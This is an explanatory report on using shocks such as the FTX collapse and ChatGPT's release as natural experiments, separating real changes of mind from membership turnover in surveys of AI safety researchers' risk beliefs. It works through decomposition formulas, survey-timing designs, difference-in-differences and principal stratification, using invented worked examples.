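# Sudden events as natural experiments on belief and membership in the AI safety field

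## How can a field's average belief about AI risk change when nobody changes their mind?

The AI safety field consists of the people who work or study to reduce risks from advanced artificial intelligence, or who receive funding to do so. Some do technical research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Others work on policy, forecasting, advocacy or grantmaking. The field overlaps with effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members use evidence and argument to decide how their money and careers can do the most good. Many of them have chosen to focus on AI risk, but many others work on global poverty or animal welfare, and a safety researcher may want nothing to do with the movement. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* draws on two surveys, one of alignment researchers and one of the wider EA community, with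 about 375 respondents in total.

A shock is a sudden event that affects many members of the field at once and that they neither caused nor foresaw. Two shocks came in November 2022. The crypto exchange FTX collapsed, and its founder had been one of the largest funders of both effective altruism and AI safety. Later that month, OpenAI released ChatGPT. If the field's average view of AI risk differs before and after a shock, the shock may have changed people's minds, but the average can also change because people have joined or left the field.

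Researchers who survey the field mostly ask about three beliefs: how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe such as human extinction (people in the field call this p(doom)), when AI will match or exceed human experts, and how much priority AI risk deserves relative to other problems. Estimates of p(doom) vary enormously. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites the AI researchers Roman Yampolskiy at 99% and Yann LeCun at effectively zero. Even within the field, answers vary enough that the mean and median differ. In an earlier survey of technical safety and strategy researchers, *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, the mean answers to two questions about existential risk were about 30% and 40%, while the medians were 20% and 30%. When answers vary this much, the average depends heavily on who responds.

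Updating is a change in one person's belief between two dates. Selection is a change in the group's average belief that comes from who leaves and who enters, without anyone updating. Stayers are members at both dates, leavers are members only at the first, and entrants are members only at the second.

Field's own data show how much composition can do. He emailed 1,090 people with experience or publications in machine learning, and 111 replied. Two thirds were academics, about a sixth worked in industry, and only ten or so were safety researchers, most of whom he had reached through a single fellowship programme in Cambridge. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), respondents rated the statement that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI. The academics averaged 3.27, the industry respondents 3.57 and the safety researchers 1.57, which gave 3.13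 for the sample as a whole. Had half the sample been safety researchers and half academics, with everyone answering exactly as they did, the average would have been 2.42. That is a drop of 0.7 on a five-point scale, and all it takes is a different mailing list. (Ten safety researchers are too few to pin down their group's mean, but the gap is large.)

A rise in AI safety researchers' average level of worry is evidence about AI if they raised their estimates after seeing new results, but not if the average rose because sceptics left the field. Outsiders usually treat it as evidence in both cases. The average itself is also hard to interpret, because people who think the risk is negligible seldom take jobs reducing it. An outsider might sensibly watch changes in the average instead, assuming that this bias is the same each year, but that works only while the field's membership stays the same.

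Selection can also be informative. If people leave because they examined the arguments and found them weak, their departure is evidence that the risk is lower than the field supposed. But their departure raises the field's average, so an outsider who sees only the average will wrongly take the rise as evidence of higher risk.

### Who leaves first

*Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* (Yudkowsky, 2007) is the best-known account of how a shock might change a group's average belief by changing its membership. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and one of the earliest writers on AI risk, wanted to explain a claim from the study of cults that a group's beliefs often grow stronger after a failed prophecy or a scandal about its founder. The usual explanation was cognitive dissonance. People who have given away their property because they expected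 flying saucers cannot bear to admit the mistake, so they look for reasons to keep believing, and each of them becomes more fanatical. This report calls that process updating. Yudkowsky proposed that selection could produce the same result.

His analogy is a technique for cooling gases. Physicists hold the atoms in a trap whose wall is slightly too high for an atom of average energy to climb. Occasionally an unusually fast atom escapes, taking more than its share of the energy, so the average energy of the rest falls. The fast atoms correspond to the doubters. When a shock comes, the more sceptical members, who had restrained the others, get fed up and leave first. Average conviction among those who remain is then higher, although none of them has changed their mind.

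In the essay's second stage, after the moderates have gone, the remaining members argue only with one another, the undecided hear one side, and individuals may become more extreme too. This is updating caused by selection. It is consistent with research on group polarization, the tendency of people who deliberate together to end up with more extreme versions of the views they started with. *Extremism and Social Learning* (Glaeser and Sunstein, 2007) says researchers have observed this tendency in many settings. It is clearer to use "evaporative cooling" only for the first stage, the hypothesis that doubters leave first and the group's average belief grows stronger as a result.

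*Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* gives only thin evidence for that first stage. In one case, a substantial fraction of the novelist Ayn Rand's followers went with Nathaniel Branden after her affair with him came out, while the loyalists stayed with Rand. In another, a small faction on a transhumanist mailing list insulted every libertarian. Most of the libertarians left, most of the others stopped posting, and the list moved to the left. Both stories are plausible, though Yudkowsky hedges the first, but nobody measured what the leavers and stayers had believed beforehand.

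Yudkowsky's most famous example comes from *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by three psychologists about a UFO group near Chicago. He cited a member who walked out as soon as the saucer failed to land. The book's larger claim was that the others then believed more firmly than ever and started to recruit. Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, went through newly unsealed archives and found close to the reverse. The group had been recruiting well before the prophecy failed, and afterwards its leader recanted and the group dissolved, leaving no members whose average belief could rise. Kelly also argues that research on failed prophecy suffers from survivorship bias, because a cult that still exists is easier to study than one that has vanished. Evaporative cooling could still occur, since it requires only that doubters leave sooner than believers. But there is much less reason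 to expect it, because Yudkowsky was trying to explain why groups believe more strongly after a failed prophecy, and that may happen much less often than he had read.

A pseudonymous post on the EA movement's main discussion site, *EA is probably undergoing "Evaporative Cooling" right now* (freedomandutility, 2022), applied the idea to effective altruism a month after FTX collapsed. It cited the collapse, the bad press and a controversy over the purchase of Wytham Abbey, a manor house, as a conference centre, but gave no figures on who had left. One commenter, Chris Leong, pointed out that criticism on the site had been almost non-stop since the collapse, which would be unlikely if the critics had left. The author agreed, but expected the criticism to dry up in a few months.

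Another commenter, lastmistborn, thought freedomandutility was wrong about who would leave. In lastmistborn's view, the people who cared most about transparency in charities or evidence-based reasoning had the most reason to be appalled, and they would leave because they held the movement's principles strongly. Of the motives the commenter listed, only the wish to escape bad publicity looked much like evaporative cooling.

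The same could happen with beliefs about AI. A person who puts the chance of catastrophe at 60% may quit because the organisations around them seem to be making matters worse, or because they no longer think the field's work can help. A colleague at 5% may stay because the job is interesting. Leaving may also have nothing to do with the belief. The failure of a crypto exchange, for example, is news about funders and leaders, and it is not obvious why it would drive out people with low estimates of AI risk rather than high ones. A simple measurement can show which of these happens.

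### The decomposition

Economists face the same problem when they study industries. An industry's productivity may rise because its firms improve, or because weak firms close and strong ones open. *Dynamic Olley-Pakes productivity decomposition with entry and exit* (Melitz and Polanec, 2015) splits the change into contributions from surviving, entering and exiting firms. The same formula can be applied to a field by replacing firms with members and productivity with beliefs.

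Let S, E and L be the mean beliefs of stayers, entrants and leavers. The subscripts 0 and 1 mark the two dates, l is the leavers' share of the members at the first date, and e is the entrants' share of the members at the second. The average at the first date is the stayers' mean plus a correction for the leavers, S₀ + l(L₀ − S₀). The average at the second date is S₁ + e(E₁ − S₁). Subtracting one from the other gives

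change in average = (S₁ − S₀) + e(E₁ − S₁) − l(L₀ − S₀)

The first term is updating among stayers, the second is entry, and the third, with its minus sign, is exit.

A hypothetical field has 200 members, and a survey asks each of them to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. Between the first survey and a second one, 50 people leave the field and 100 join.

| Group | People | Mean estimate, first date | Mean estimate, second date |
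|---|---|---|---|
| Stayers | 150 | 22% | 24% |
| Leavers | 50 | 10% | – |
| Entrants | 100 | – | 15% |
| Whole field | 200, then 250 | 19% | 20.4% |

The average rises by 1.4 percentage points, which is the sum of the contributions from updating, exit and entry. People who stayed raised their average estimate from 22% to 24%, so updating contributes +2 points. Leavers were a quarter of the old membership (l = 0.25) and averaged only 10%, so exit contributes −0.25 × (10 − 22) = +3 points. Entrants are two fifths of the new membership (e = 0.4) and average 15%, so entry contributes 0.4 × (15 − 24) = −3.6 points.

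Departures raised the average by more than the stayers' changes of mind did, and the newcomers cancelled most of both increases. The two averages alone show only that the field became slightly more worried. If the stayers had remained at 22%, exit would still have added 3 percentage points and entry would have subtracted 2.8, so the average would have risen from 19% to 19.2%. With no entrants either, it would have risen to 22% without anyone changing their mind.

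The dispute about who leaves first is about whether L₀ is above or below S₀. Evaporative cooling means that it is below, as in the example. If the 50 leavers had instead averaged 34%, exit would have contributed −3 points, and the field's average would have fallen from 25% to 20.4% even though its stayers had become more worried. If leavers and stayers had the same mean, exit would contribute nothing, however many people left. Both means are from the first date, so a test needs beliefs recorded before the shock.

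In a fast-growing field, entry can outweigh every other influence on the average belief. If membership triples between two dates, at least two thirds of the members at the second date are entrants. If nobody has left and entrants average nine points lower than stayers, as in the example, the average falls by six points.

The formula compares entrants with stayers at the second date and leavers with stayers at the first. Melitz and Polanec review older methods that measure all three groups against a single benchmark. Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan use the overall average at the first date, and Griliches and Regev use the midpoint of the two overall averages. Each method accounts for the full 1.4-point change in the invented field but divides it differently among the groups.

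| Benchmark | Stayers | Entrants | Leavers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayers at the same date | +2.00 | −3.60 | +3.00 |
| Overall average at the first date (19%) | +0.75 | −1.60 | +2.25 |
| Midpoint of the two averages (19.7%) | +0.855 | −1.88 | +2.425 |

Melitz and Polanec justify their choice by how each group's presence affects the result. The stayers' term is the change that would have occurred with no entry or exit. The entrants' term is the difference made by adding them to the stayers at the later date, and the leavers' term works the same way at the earlier date. A single benchmark can credit selection with a change it didn't cause. Suppose everyone, inside the field and outside it, moves from 10% to 15%. Selection should then get no credit for the rise, because it makes no difference who joins or leaves. Yet if the benchmark is the first-date average and entrants make up two fifths of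 the membership, entry receives 0.4 × (15 − 10) = 2 of the 5 points. In Slovenian manufacturing, where productivity rose by 40 to 50% between 1995 and 2000, Melitz and Polanec found that the bias in measuring entry and exit amounted to as much as 10 percentage points of growth. So a claim that selection explains some fraction of a change in belief means little without a stated benchmark.

The arithmetic holds for means but not for medians. Surveys of p(doom) often report the median, with good reason, because a few very high answers can raise the mean a lot.

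### Membership, cross-sections and panels

Using the formula requires knowing whether each person was a member at each date, which depends first on how membership is defined. Field let respondents describe their own current work. The earlier survey of existential risk recorded which organisation people belonged to, and nobody marked DeepMind. AE Studio surveyed alignment researchers and effective altruists separately. After a shock, the same person can count as a member under one definition but not another. For example, a researcher might lose an FTX-funded grant, stop calling herself an effective altruist, and continue the same research on her savings. She has left the field if membership is defined by funding, but not if it is defined by work. She would also drop out of a survey of effective altruists but remain in one of alignment researchers.

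The survey's design also affects whether researchers can separate updating from entry and exit. In a cross-section, researchers survey whoever responds at one date. Two cross-sections of the invented field would yield only the averages, 19% and 20.4%, which many combinations of updating, entry and exit could produce. In a panel, researchers return to the same people. Those whose answers they can link individually are called matched respondents, and their answers supply S₀ and S₁ directly. A panel can also supply L₀, but only if researchers can distinguish people who left the field from people who stayed but didn't answer the second questionnaire.

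Repeating an anonymous survey and hoping that some people answer both times does not solve this problem. About one person in ten answered Field's invitation. If one member in ten answers each survey, independently, then one in a hundred answers both. In the invented field, that is one or two of the 150 stayers.

A head count gives every member of the field equal weight, but in what the field publishes and posts, people who write more count for more. Melitz and Polanec's full formula allows for unequal weights, in their case each firm's market share. It splits the survivors' contribution into a change in the plain average and a change in how closely market share goes with productivity. If half of the 150 stayers are at 12% and half at 32%, and the two halves write equally often, the average opinion in print is 22%. If the less worried half then writes only a quarter of the posts, that average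 rises to 27%, even though nobody has updated or left. The libertarians who stopped posting on Yudkowsky's mailing list would have shifted its average opinion in this way, in addition to the shift caused by those who unsubscribed.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

The three terms sort people by whether they were in the field at each of two dates. They leave out what happened to anyone between those dates, which is a serious gap when studying a shock.

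The 50 leavers averaged 10% at the first date. If the shock persuaded them that the case for AI risk had been weak all along, they might have dropped to 2% and then resigned. The table would be unchanged and the whole effect would count as exit, even though they left because they changed their minds. A survey that followed all 200 original members would have found 150 people up by two points and 50 down by eight, an average fall of half a point, in a year when the field's average rose. If the leavers had instead risen to 30% and resigned in despair, the original members would have risen by 6.5 points on average, and the table would still be the same. Someone has to question people after they have left to tell these cases apart.

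New entrants can also hide changes of mind. The 100 entrants may each have put the risk at 5% a year earlier, raised their estimate to 15% after trying a new AI system, and changed careers as a result. Their estimate is still below the stayers' 24%, so their arrival lowers the field's average by 3.6 points. Surveys would then show average concern in the field falling because people who had become more worried about AI joined it.

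The exit term can also understate the effect of exits. If the discussion becomes more one-sided after sceptics leave, the polarization that Glaeser and Sunstein describe would push the stayers' estimates up. The formula counts that rise as updating, although it would not have happened without the exits.

The three terms also don't identify causes. The stayers' two points might come from the shock, from a year of ordinary news about AI, or from a change in the question's wording (Field defined human-level AI for his respondents partly because answers are sensitive to the definition). Attributing any of the terms to a shock requires a comparison with people it did not reach, or reached less.

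### The shocks

The first two events below fell nineteen days apart, so two surveys taken before and after November 2022 span both. The later two are decisions by organisations, and they count as shocks only for people who took no part in them and did not expect them.

- 11 November 2022: FTX files for bankruptcy. Recipients of grants from its charitable arm lose money they had counted on, and effective altruism becomes publicly associated with the firm's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried.
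- 30 November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT, and a general audience can try a capable language model for the first time.
- January 2024: MIRI, until then known for technical research, announces that it will put policy and public communication first.
- March 2025: 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation that has steered many effective altruists into AI safety, announces that it will concentrate on risks from human-level AI.

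## What must be true before a shock counts as a natural experiment?

If the field's average estimate of AI risk was higher in 2023 than in 2021, two years of news, hiring and argument could explain the rise. A shock makes the cause easier to identify because it has a date and affects people to different degrees. Researchers can compare answers from just before it with answers from just after, when little else has had time to change. They can also compare people it affected differently. A researcher living on an FTX grant lost her income when FTX collapsed in November 2022, while a colleague on a university salary did not. The change in the colleague's beliefs over the following year is a rough estimate of how hers would have changed without the collapse.

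A natural experiment is an event outside the researcher's control that exposes some people and not others, nearly as if by chance. Most shocks don't fully meet this definition. FTX's charitable arm did not award grants by lottery, and the people who won them may have differed from everyone else before FTX collapsed. Even a lottery would not be enough, because researchers must also assume that the shock affects the outcome only through the channel under study, which is called the exclusion condition. Someone who loses a grant may also lose a desk in a shared office and contact with colleagues there. If her estimate of AI risk then falls, the lost money and the lost conversations are both possible causes.

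### Splitting a survey that was already running

When an unexpected event occurs during a survey, researchers can compare people who answered before it with people who answered after it. The two groups should be similar because respondents did not pick their interview dates with the event in mind. Muñoz, Falcó-Gimeno and Hernández (2020), in *Unexpected Event during Survey Design*, named this design and reviewed 44 published studies that used it, on events from terrorist attacks to flu epidemics.

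The comparison works only if nobody saw the event coming. People who expect it may change their answers in advance or put off the questionnaire until the event is over. Of the 206 published studies reviewed in the blog post *Unexpected events and causal inference*, 49 concern events that people expected, such as Ramadan and the European Song Contest. Bertoli, Jakli and Pascoe (2026), in *Analyzing the impact of events through surveys*, treat surprise as a matter of degree, since most people know that an attack or a scandal could happen even if they don't know when. They advise checking whether respondents, or insiders who could influence them, knew about the particular event. MIRI and 80,000 Hours chose when to announce their changes of strategy, so they could have prepared their audiences.

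The interview date must also affect answers only through the event, which is the exclusion condition applied to dates. The 2016 terrorist attack in Nice took place during Bastille Day celebrations, so either could have caused a later change in political attitudes. A slow trend causes the same problem. If concern about AI rises a little every week, late respondents will be more concerned than early ones, whatever date separates the two groups. Events also prompt reactions, such as government statements and press coverage. Muñoz and colleagues call these collateral events, and treat the estimate as the joint effect of the event and the reactions to it.

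Finally, people who answer early must resemble people who answer late, and often they don't. In the European Social Survey, which sends interviewers to people's homes, Muñoz and colleagues found that older, less educated and jobless respondents tended to be interviewed sooner. In most of the 21 countries they examined, people who took more attempts to reach answered later. Early and late respondents can also differ if interviewers work through a country region by region. *Nonrandom Timing, Biased Inference?* (Stecher 2026) examines this problem in surveys around the 2015 attack on Garissa University College in Kenya. In an online survey of the AI safety field, regular forum readers would probably see the link on the first day, while people who have drifted away would answer after the third reminder, if at all. If a shock came halfway through, the group surveyed before it would then consist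 mostly of the field's core, and the group surveyed after it mostly of people on the fringe.

Muñoz and colleagues demonstrate how to handle these problems with a study of the attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* in Paris on 7 January 2015. Interviewers for the European Social Survey were working in France from late October 2014 to early March 2015, and they asked people to rate their satisfaction with the national government from 0 to 10. Political scientists expect approval to rise after an attack, as people "rally round the flag". Among 1,867 respondents, those who answered after the attack gave ratings 0.88 points higher on average, almost half a standard deviation.

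The later respondents, however, were younger, more educated, harder to reach and less likely to support the governing party than the earlier ones. Muñoz and colleagues therefore kept only interviews from the 20 days on either side of the attack, which reduced most of these differences but left only about 300 people. They then weighted the earlier respondents to match the later ones on traits such as age, education, employment and past vote, and adjusted for region. The estimate rose to 1.07 points. The groups still differed in the number of contact attempts. Muñoz and colleagues could not match them on this because the difference was so large that a few respondents would have determined the result.

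They also ran placebo tests, which *Placebo Tests for Causal Inference* describes as checks for an association that should be absent. For example, researchers can pretend the attack happened on an earlier date, look at the same dates in other survey rounds, or test questions the attack should not have affected. If a jump appears there too, something other than the attack is probably causing it.

For questions about membership, the most relevant check is whether the event changed who was willing to answer. Only 8 of the 44 studies ran this check, although 40 adjusted for respondents' characteristics. After FTX collapsed, members who felt angry or ashamed might have ignored a questionnaire about effective altruism (one large survey of the movement was running at the time). The average answer could then change within days even if nobody had changed their mind or left. Few people can change careers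 in 20 days, so a short window largely rules out exit from the field as an explanation. A jump would have to come from people changing their minds, from a change in who responds, or from a change in what people will admit.

### How reliable have such studies been?

Frese (2024), in *Fitting z-curves to estimate the size of the UESD file drawer*, collected 1,095 estimates from studies of this kind published between 2019 and 2023. The z-curve method measures how many standard errors each statistically significant result lies from zero. Barely significant results suggest that many similar attempts fell just short, and results far from zero suggest that repeat studies would usually find a significant effect again. About half of the published estimates were significant, but the curve implied that only a third should have been. Frese estimates that roughly one non-significant result is missing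 for every significant one in print, and that 56% of the significant results would be significant again if the studies were repeated exactly. That compares well with the 39% that held up in a large replication project in psychology.

*Unexpected events and causal inference* suggests that results may be missing because researchers seldom study events they expect to have no effect, and not necessarily because they left studies unpublished. A more serious worry is that a result can replicate and still be wrong. If late respondents differ from early ones in every round of a survey, repeating the study will reproduce the same bias.

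That bias appears to be common. *Type I Error Inflation in Unexpected Event During Survey Designs*, a preprint based on surveys from 40 countries, reports more than 45 million placebo tests. The standard method should produce a false positive 5% of the time, but it did so more than 10% of the time. The main causes were trends in people's answers and changes in who was answering as fieldwork went on. Selection among respondents therefore causes error even in large national surveys, whose organisers work hard to prevent it.

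### Asking the same people again

A panel avoids much of this trouble by comparing each person's answer after the shock with the same person's answer before it. Bertoli and colleagues show what it removes. In a comparison between two different groups of respondents,

observed difference = effect of the event + differences between the respondents + other changes over time + anticipation + changes in misreporting

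A panel eliminates the differences between respondents, because the same people answer both times. The other errors remain, and the panel adds conditioning, in which answering the first questionnaire affects answers to the second. Some people repeat their earlier answer to look consistent. If a shock raises estimates by 5 points on average and a fifth of respondents repeat themselves, the measured rise will be about 4 points. Conditioning tends to be worse when the two questionnaires are close together, but a longer gap leaves more time for other events to change people's minds.

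Bertoli and colleagues propose a way to avoid conditioning. Researchers give everyone two different questionnaires and randomise which one each person completes before the event and which one after, so nobody answers the same question twice. But the researchers have to know the date of the event in advance, which rules out shocks. The method also needs a large sample. In simulations where a fifth of panel respondents repeated their answers, the ordinary panel was better with 1,000 people, and the new design became better only at about 3,500. Field's and AE Studio's surveys each had far fewer than 1,000 respondents.

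With samples that small, a panel's precision matters as much as its control over membership. Suppose members' estimates of p(doom) have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, and a shock splits a survey the size of Field's, 111 people, in half. The margin of error on the difference between the halves is about 9 points, so a real change of 2 or 3 points would be too small to detect. If the same 111 people instead answer twice, with a correlation of 0.8 between their answers, the margin shrinks to about 3 points, which is still larger than the two-point rise among stayers in the previous section's invented field.

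Panels also lose people, and those who respond both times may be more committed than other stayers, so their updating may not be typical.

Without a comparison group, a panel survey cannot separate the effect of a shock from the effect of other news. Bargsted (2025), in *The Longitudinal Unexpected Event during Survey Design*, recommends using panels that were already running when an event occurred, with Chile's 2022 constitutional referendum as the example. Extra survey waves help researchers check the design's assumptions and see how long an effect lasts, and let them compare changes between people whom the event affected differently.

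### Comparing people hit hard with people hit less

The standard method for that comparison is difference-in-differences. Researchers measure how much the exposed group changed and subtract the change in the unexposed group over the same period:

effect = (exposed after − exposed before) − (unexposed after − unexposed before)

The parallel-trends assumption requires that the two groups' averages would have changed by the same amount without the shock, even if they started at different levels. *Difference-in-Differences with Compositional Changes* (Sant'Anna and Xu, 2023) applies this assumption to people with the same traits, such as age and type of job, so the groups as a whole don't have to follow parallel trends. The exposed group must also not have reacted to the shock before it arrived.

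The method can estimate a shock's effects on updating and exit separately. Suppose a funder collapsed between the two surveys, and 80 of the invented field's 200 original members held its grants. Of those 80, 32 left the field, as did 18 of the other 120. The "before" figures are exit rates from the preceding year, which are also invented.

| Outcome | Grant holders | Other members | Difference-in-differences |
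|---|---|---|---|
| Stayers' mean estimate, before and after | 22%, then 24% | 22%, then 24% | 0 points |
| Share leaving, preceding year and year of collapse | 12%, then 40% | 10%, then 15% | +23 points |

Estimates among those who stayed rose by two points in both groups, so losing a grant does not explain the rise. The exit rate rose by 28 points among grant holders and by 5 among the others. Losing a grant accounts for the 23-point difference, or about 18 of the 32 grant holders who left.

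Entry is harder to study, because nobody who joins after the collapse can have held one of the lost grants. Researchers have to assign exposure to something that existed beforehand, such as a university group or a city. Suppose groups with money from the failed funder recruited 30 newcomers per 100 members in the year before the collapse and 25 in the year after, while other groups went from 30 to 45. Recruitment fell by 5 in the funded groups and rose by 15 in the others, so the estimated effect is −5 − 15 = −20 newcomers per 100 members.

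A fast-growing field can easily violate parallel trends. If one set of groups recruited 10 people a year and another recruited 40, and both would have doubled their intake without the shock, the first would gain 10 recruits and the second 40. The formula would then give an effect of 30 recruits even if the shock had no effect. Comparing growth rates would avoid this error, but only if the growth rates would have moved together without the shock.

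Difference-in-differences also cancels any effect that both groups share. The zero in the table means that losing a grant made no difference to stayers' beliefs, but the collapse itself may still have changed them, since members with and without grants read the same news and may have reacted the same way. This is a particular problem for the launch of ChatGPT, which people could try whether or not they held a grant. A study of the launch would have to compare degrees of exposure, for instance between members who had already used similar models and members who had not.

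### When the shock changes who is in each group

The example assumes that researchers can follow individuals. Suppose instead that they run two anonymous surveys with perfect response rates and ask everyone whether they had held a grant from the failed funder. They leave out entrants, who are easy to identify.

At the first date, the grant holders' mean estimate is 17.2% and the other members' is 20.2%. Both are below the stayers' 22% because they include the future leavers, who average 10%. At the second date the leavers have gone and both groups average 24%. Difference-in-differences gives (24 − 17.2) − (24 − 20.2) = 3 points. This comes entirely from exit, although it looks as if losing a grant made people more worried about AI. The panel estimate of that effect was zero. 40% of the grant holders left, compared with 15% of the others, and multiplying this 25-point difference by the 12-point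 gap between stayers' and leavers' estimates gives 3 points.

Economists met this problem when they studied Napster, an early file-sharing service. Hong (2013), in *Measuring the Effect of Napster on Recorded Music Sales*, treated its arrival as a shock that only internet users experienced. Simply comparing changes in music spending between households with and without internet access could mislead, because the group of internet users changed between 1996 and 2002, the years Hong's data covered. Sant'Anna and Xu explain that early users were younger, richer and more educated, while later users were more varied and included more households that would have spent little on music anyway. These newcomers could lower average spending among internet users, and a simple comparison would attribute the drop to Napster.

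Hong therefore matched similar households across periods as well as between users and non-users. The results suggested that file sharing explained about 20% of the fall in record sales, mostly through households with children aged 6 to 17. Studies of AI safety face much the same problem, since ChatGPT probably brought people into the field who differed from those already there.

Sant'Anna and Xu derive a more general correction. Take a person in the exposed group who answers after the shock, and call her answer Y and her recorded traits X. The three other sets of respondents supply an estimate of what she would have answered without the shock:

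effect = average of Y − [m₁₀(X) + m₀₁(X) − m₀₀(X)], over exposed people who answered after the shock

Here m₁₀(X) is the mean answer before the shock among exposed people with her traits. Among unexposed people with the same traits, the mean is m₀₀(X) before the shock and m₀₁(X) after it. The formula adds the change in the unexposed mean, m₀₁(X) − m₀₀(X), to the earlier exposed mean, m₁₀(X). Each comparison is between people with the same traits, so the change in the mix of traits no longer matters.

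The estimate is less precise because the formula cannot pool information about people's traits from both dates. To help researchers decide whether to accept this loss of precision, Sant'Anna and Xu provide a test that compares their estimate with one that assumes an unchanged mix. A large gap between the two is a sign that the mix matters. They applied the test to a study of corruption after a 2008 cut in tariffs between South Africa and Mozambique and found no significant sign of a problem. Their estimates were close to the original ones.

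The correction can adjust only for traits that the surveys record. If all the leavers in the invented field had been students and all the stayers employed researchers, comparing only employed researchers would give the right answer, zero. But if the sceptics leave and have the same ages, jobs and degrees as the believers, matching on those traits will not remove the false three points. The trait that matters most is what people believed before the shock, and an anonymous survey taken afterwards can't measure it.

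Matching people on whether they call themselves effective altruists would be a mistake, because the collapse of FTX may have changed who uses the label. Some people who used it in 2021 had presumably dropped it by 2023, and those who still used it may have been unusually loyal. Muñoz and colleagues warn against the same mistake in studies of political scandals, where a scandal can change who identifies with the governing party. It is safer to match on traits that the shock could not have altered, such as age or the year someone first worked on AI safety. If researchers lose track of people who left, even with linked surveys, they may have to settle for bounds, the lowest and highest effects compatible with the data.

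### Evidence shocks and money shocks

A study that finds a shock changed people's beliefs still has to explain how, and the field's shocks differ greatly in what came with them. The table classifies the shocks by channel, and its entries are judgements about the events, not measurements.

| Shock | Evidence about AI | Money | Reputation | Publicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTX collapse | Almost none | Large losses for grant holders | Severe damage to effective altruism | Heavy, mostly about the firm and its founder |
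| ChatGPT launch | Substantial, especially for people new to such models | Little at first | Worry about AI may seem less eccentric | Enormous, about AI itself |
| MIRI's change of strategy | Indirect, through what its leaders think | Mainly affects its own staff | Slight | Mostly within the field |
| 80,000 Hours' change of strategy | Indirect, through its staff's judgement | Little directly | Ties effective altruism more closely to AI | Steers its readers towards AI |

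FTX's bankruptcy did not make AI systems more capable or harder to control, so a member who put the risk of catastrophe at 20% had no direct reason to change that figure. In the decomposition, a pure money shock should leave S₁ − S₀ unchanged and affect the average estimate through exit and entry. If the average later shifts more among people who depended on the money than among others, the most likely explanations are selection and changed incentives. Someone paid by a funder worried about AI has a reason to find the worry convincing, or at least to say so, and loses that reason when the pay stops. A panel can help distinguish these explanations because it shows whether individual stayers changed their answers, as they would if incentives were responsible rather than selection.

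A funding collapse could also change p(doom) estimates indirectly, in two ways. Less money for safety research may make AI more dangerous, which is a reason to raise one's estimate. Members who relied on leaders who had trusted Sam Bankman-Fried might also trust those leaders less about AI, which is a reason to lower it. The two effects could partly cancel out. Questions about when AI will match human experts are a better measure than p(doom) for studying a funding collapse. They avoid most of the first problem, because safety funding probably has little influence on that date.

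The launch of a new model provides evidence about AI, so stayers have good reason to update their beliefs. They may update in different directions, because the same model can seem alarmingly capable to one person and reassuringly easy to control to another. The launch also attracts entrants, so all three terms of the decomposition can change at once.

A placebo question could help here, such as whether a nuclear war will break out in the next decade. ChatGPT's release gave no evidence about that, so if the field's average answer also jumped after the release, the likely reason would be that different people were answering. If the average didn't jump, that would be weaker evidence that the same people were answering, since newcomers might differ from older members about AI but agree with them about nuclear war.

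Answers people gave in the nineteen days between FTX's bankruptcy and ChatGPT's release reflect FTX alone, but few people could have left the field that quickly. Over a longer period, comparing FTX grant holders with other members can remove the effect of ChatGPT, provided ChatGPT changed both groups by the same amount. That might not hold if, for example, grant holders were mostly young newcomers, who could have been more surprised by ChatGPT than people who had followed language models for years.

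## If a shock drives people out, whose change of belief can still be measured?

A panel that follows the same people before and after a shock can still give misleading results if the shock affects who stays. Suppose a funder fails in a year when ordinary news about AI leads half of all members to raise their risk estimates by 10 points and the other half to lower theirs by 10, with the same split among the funder's grant holders and everyone else. Losing a grant changes nobody's mind, but it pushes out half of the grant holders who had become less worried. Of every 100 grant holders, 50 who raised their estimates and 25 who lowered them remain, so the average rise among those who stay is 3.3 points. Members without these grants all stay, and their average change is zero. Grant holders therefore seem to have become more worried than other members, but the difference comes entirely from who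 left.

Awarding the grants by lottery wouldn't help, because the two groups become different only after the shock. Staying in the field is an intermediate variable, meaning that the shock affects it and it may in turn be related to belief. Jiang, Yang and Ding (2022) explain that comparing only people who share one observed value of such a variable, here those who stayed, has no valid causal interpretation unless that value is as good as random among people with the same exposure and the same recorded traits. That condition is unlikely to hold here, because people seldom leave a career at random.

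### Four kinds of member

*Principal Stratification in Causal Inference* (Frangakis and Rubin, 2002) proposes grouping people by what they would do under each condition. Statisticians call these groups principal strata, and a study of exits has four.

| Type of member | If exposed | If not exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Stays either way | In the field | In the field |
| Leaves only if exposed | Out | In the field |
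| Stays only if exposed | In the field | Out |
| Leaves either way | Out | Out |

The shock's effect on what people believe as members is defined only for those who would stay in the field whether or not it hit them, because only they have a belief inside the field under both conditions. Comparing all exposed stayers with all unexposed stayers is unfair, because the exposed group may include people who stay only if exposed, and the unexposed group includes people who would have left had the shock hit them. If exposure was as good as random, it is fair to compare exposed and unexposed people of the same type (those who would make the same choices about staying with and without the shock), because a person's type doesn't depend on whether the shock hit them.

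Statisticians have faced the same problem in medicine. Rubin (2006), in *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification*, used the example of a drug's effect on quality of life in a trial where some patients die. *Estimating the palliative effect of percutaneous endoscopic gastrostomy in an observational registry*, a study of feeding tubes, sorts patients into the same four groups, but by survival instead of staying, and defines the tube's effect for patients who would be alive with or without it.

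*Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* objects to the method on the grounds that the group of interest is an unknown and possibly very small subset of the population, and that identifying the effect requires assumptions no real experiment could prove false. The objection applies to the AI safety field too. People who would stay whatever happened may be the field's most committed members, and an outsider may care more about how the shock changed the views of everyone who was in the field at the time.

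### Lee's bounds

Nobody can observe whether a person would have stayed or left under the other condition, but exit rates limit how many people of each type there can be. Lee (2009), in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, used such limits to study the Job Corps, an American programme that trains disadvantaged people aged 16 to 24. A lottery decided who could enrol. Lee wanted to know whether the programme raised wages, but only people with jobs have wages, and the programme also affected who had a job.

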